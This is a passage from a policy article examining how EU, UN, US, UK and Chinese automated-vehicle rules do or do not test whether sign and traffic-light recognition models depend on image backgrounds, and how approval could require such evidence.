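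EU Regulation 2021/1958 covers intelligent speed assistance, a feature that tells the driver the speed limit and reacts when the car exceeds it. The EU has required the feature in all new cars since July 2024. In the regulation's road test, the system must determine the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance driven, which is one of the few numerical requirements in these rules that directly concern sign recognition.

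The 400 km drive is a weak test of background dependence. A system can show the wrong speed limit for 40 km and still meet the 90% requirement. If wooded roads made up 8% of the route, it could be wrong on all of them and pass. Manufacturers may also combine the camera with map data, so a correct limit doesn't show that the camera read the sign. The test is reasonable for a feature that the driver can override, but a pass would be poor evidence that a car could be trusted to set its own speed.

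The EU AI Act does little to fill this gap directly, because most of its requirements for high-risk AI don't apply by themselves to vehicles under type approval. Instead, the European Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The requirements include using data that suit the geographical and contextual setting in which the system will operate. If the Commission carried that wording into vehicle law, manufacturers would have a clearer duty to show that their data include the relevant backgrounds. But representative data would not prove that a model was insensitive to background changes.

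### The United States, the United Kingdom and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The regulator, NHTSA, doesn't approve vehicles before sale, but it can investigate defects and seek recalls. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems was in force. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a review of how 81 existing standards apply to new vehicle designs, especially automated ones. Adapting an existing standard to cars without steering wheels doesn't add a test of camera-based sign recognition.

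The US vote for the global template doesn't change this yet. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for incorporating some or all of the template, or to tell the UN forum why it can't. In July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), possible chapters include the safety case and advanced verification and validation methods, and the comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

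Congress was considering stronger requirements. The SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026), and a House panel advanced it in February 2026. A separate transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would create a federal framework for automated commercial vehicles. Holland & Knight (2026) report that a House committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 in May, but in June it was unclear whether Congress would agree on broader rules for automated vehicles. If the law required a safety case, NHTSA would at least have a document to check for evidence about reliance on background pixels.

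The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is law, but the government planned to start its full authorisation scheme only in the second half of 2027. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of a careful and competent human driver. It leaves the technical detail to later rules, which the law firm Shoosmiths, in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, expects the UK to align with the UN approach. The Act again covers background dependence only by implication, since a careful driver would not ignore a red light because a wall stood behind it.

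China may add more specific tests. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China's mandatory national standard will set more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 than the UN template does. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that the standard was complete and going through approval in June 2026, and also mentions standardised test scenarios. Such scenarios make results comparable between manufacturers, but they would reveal background dependence only if the same sign or light appeared against several backgrounds, including some that the developers had not seen.

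| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Background dependence |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Objection period still open; binding later where countries apply it | Implied by the safety case and foreseeable scenarios |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Established, but only a template | Implied in the same way |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for fully automated vehicles | Implied by safety across the ODD |
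| EU Regulation 2021/1958 | Binding for speed assistance in new cars | Implied only as far as the test route includes it |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but reaches vehicles mainly through future vehicle rules | Implied by its data requirements |
| US federal safety standards | Binding through self-certification, with no specific rule for automated driving | No specific requirement |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law, with the full scheme planned for 2027 | Implied by the careful-driver standard |
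| China's mandatory standard | In approval in June 2026 | Depends on the test scenarios |

### Should approval include tests of the model itself?

Regulators disagree about how closely approval should examine the AI model, and their discussion is about AI in general, not backgrounds. Germany and Japan proposed recommended requirements that cover datasets, test criteria and thresholds, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The Netherlands prefers an AI management system, in which authorities would examine how a company handles data, development, testing and changes. The Dutch presentation lists as one advantage of this approach that authorities would not need AI test procedures for each product.

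There is a strong case for testing the model itself where the vehicle's behaviour hides the weakness. Radar or a map may correct the camera's errors during every track test, then fail to do so at a temporary traffic light. A track can also show the camera only a few backgrounds, while a team can run a detector on thousands of images with swapped backgrounds overnight. And a company can manage its data well, document every decision and still train a network that relies too much on the sky, which only a test of the model would reveal.

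End-to-end systems make the problem harder. Japan told the UN drafting group that because these systems are black boxes, authorities have a limited view of how they make decisions and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the issues before considering specific requirements. An end-to-end model may also have no separate sign reader to test, so a rule written for detectors might not cover the newest designs.

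One argument against requiring a particular background-swap program is that developers would have a reason to train on its edits, which can raise the score without making the car safer. Vehicle rules also take years to change, while test methods improve quickly. A model's test result can mislead, because another sensor may reliably correct the model's failure, or a poor tracker may discard a passing model's detections. *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from CLEPA, the trade group for European suppliers, argues more generally that technology-neutral rules let suppliers support different designs without tying them to one technical solution.

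Management audits can also miss background dependence. According to a UN proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing AI development. An assessor who doesn't know about background dependence can confirm that a company followed its process without noticing that the process never checks for it.

The UN group on AI in vehicles is preparing a reference document that could help. An early draft lists black-box behaviour, distribution shift and insufficient test coverage among the risks, and background dependence could fall under all three. Canada suggested adding bias in the form of systematic performance disparities, which would cover a detector that misses far more lights under bridges than elsewhere. Two industry groups, OICA and CLEPA, proposed removing the separate paragraph on these disparities and keeping the one before it. The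 change may be only editorial, but a separate entry would make it harder for a manufacturer to rely on good average performance. The formal document is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

A UN text on AI in safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment, while the Dutch proposal aims to avoid approving each model update again. Repeating a full approval for every update could delay useful safety fixes, but updates still need testing because two trained copies of the same network can rely on different pixels. A reasonable compromise would let manufacturers install an update without a new approval if they repeat their background tests and performance doesn't get worse for any safety-relevant group.

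The better rule would name the hazard and require evidence, but let manufacturers choose how to produce it. A manufacturer would have to list the backgrounds in its ODD, show how often the system misses or falsely detects each safety-critical object against them, and explain how it separated the effect of the background from the effect of editing the images. The evidence could be detections for a system with a detector or, for an end-to-end system, how it brakes and steers when the scene behind a red light changes. Such a rule would fit the mandate of the UN group that will revise the rules, which calls for performance-based and technology-neutral proposals. The group is due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.
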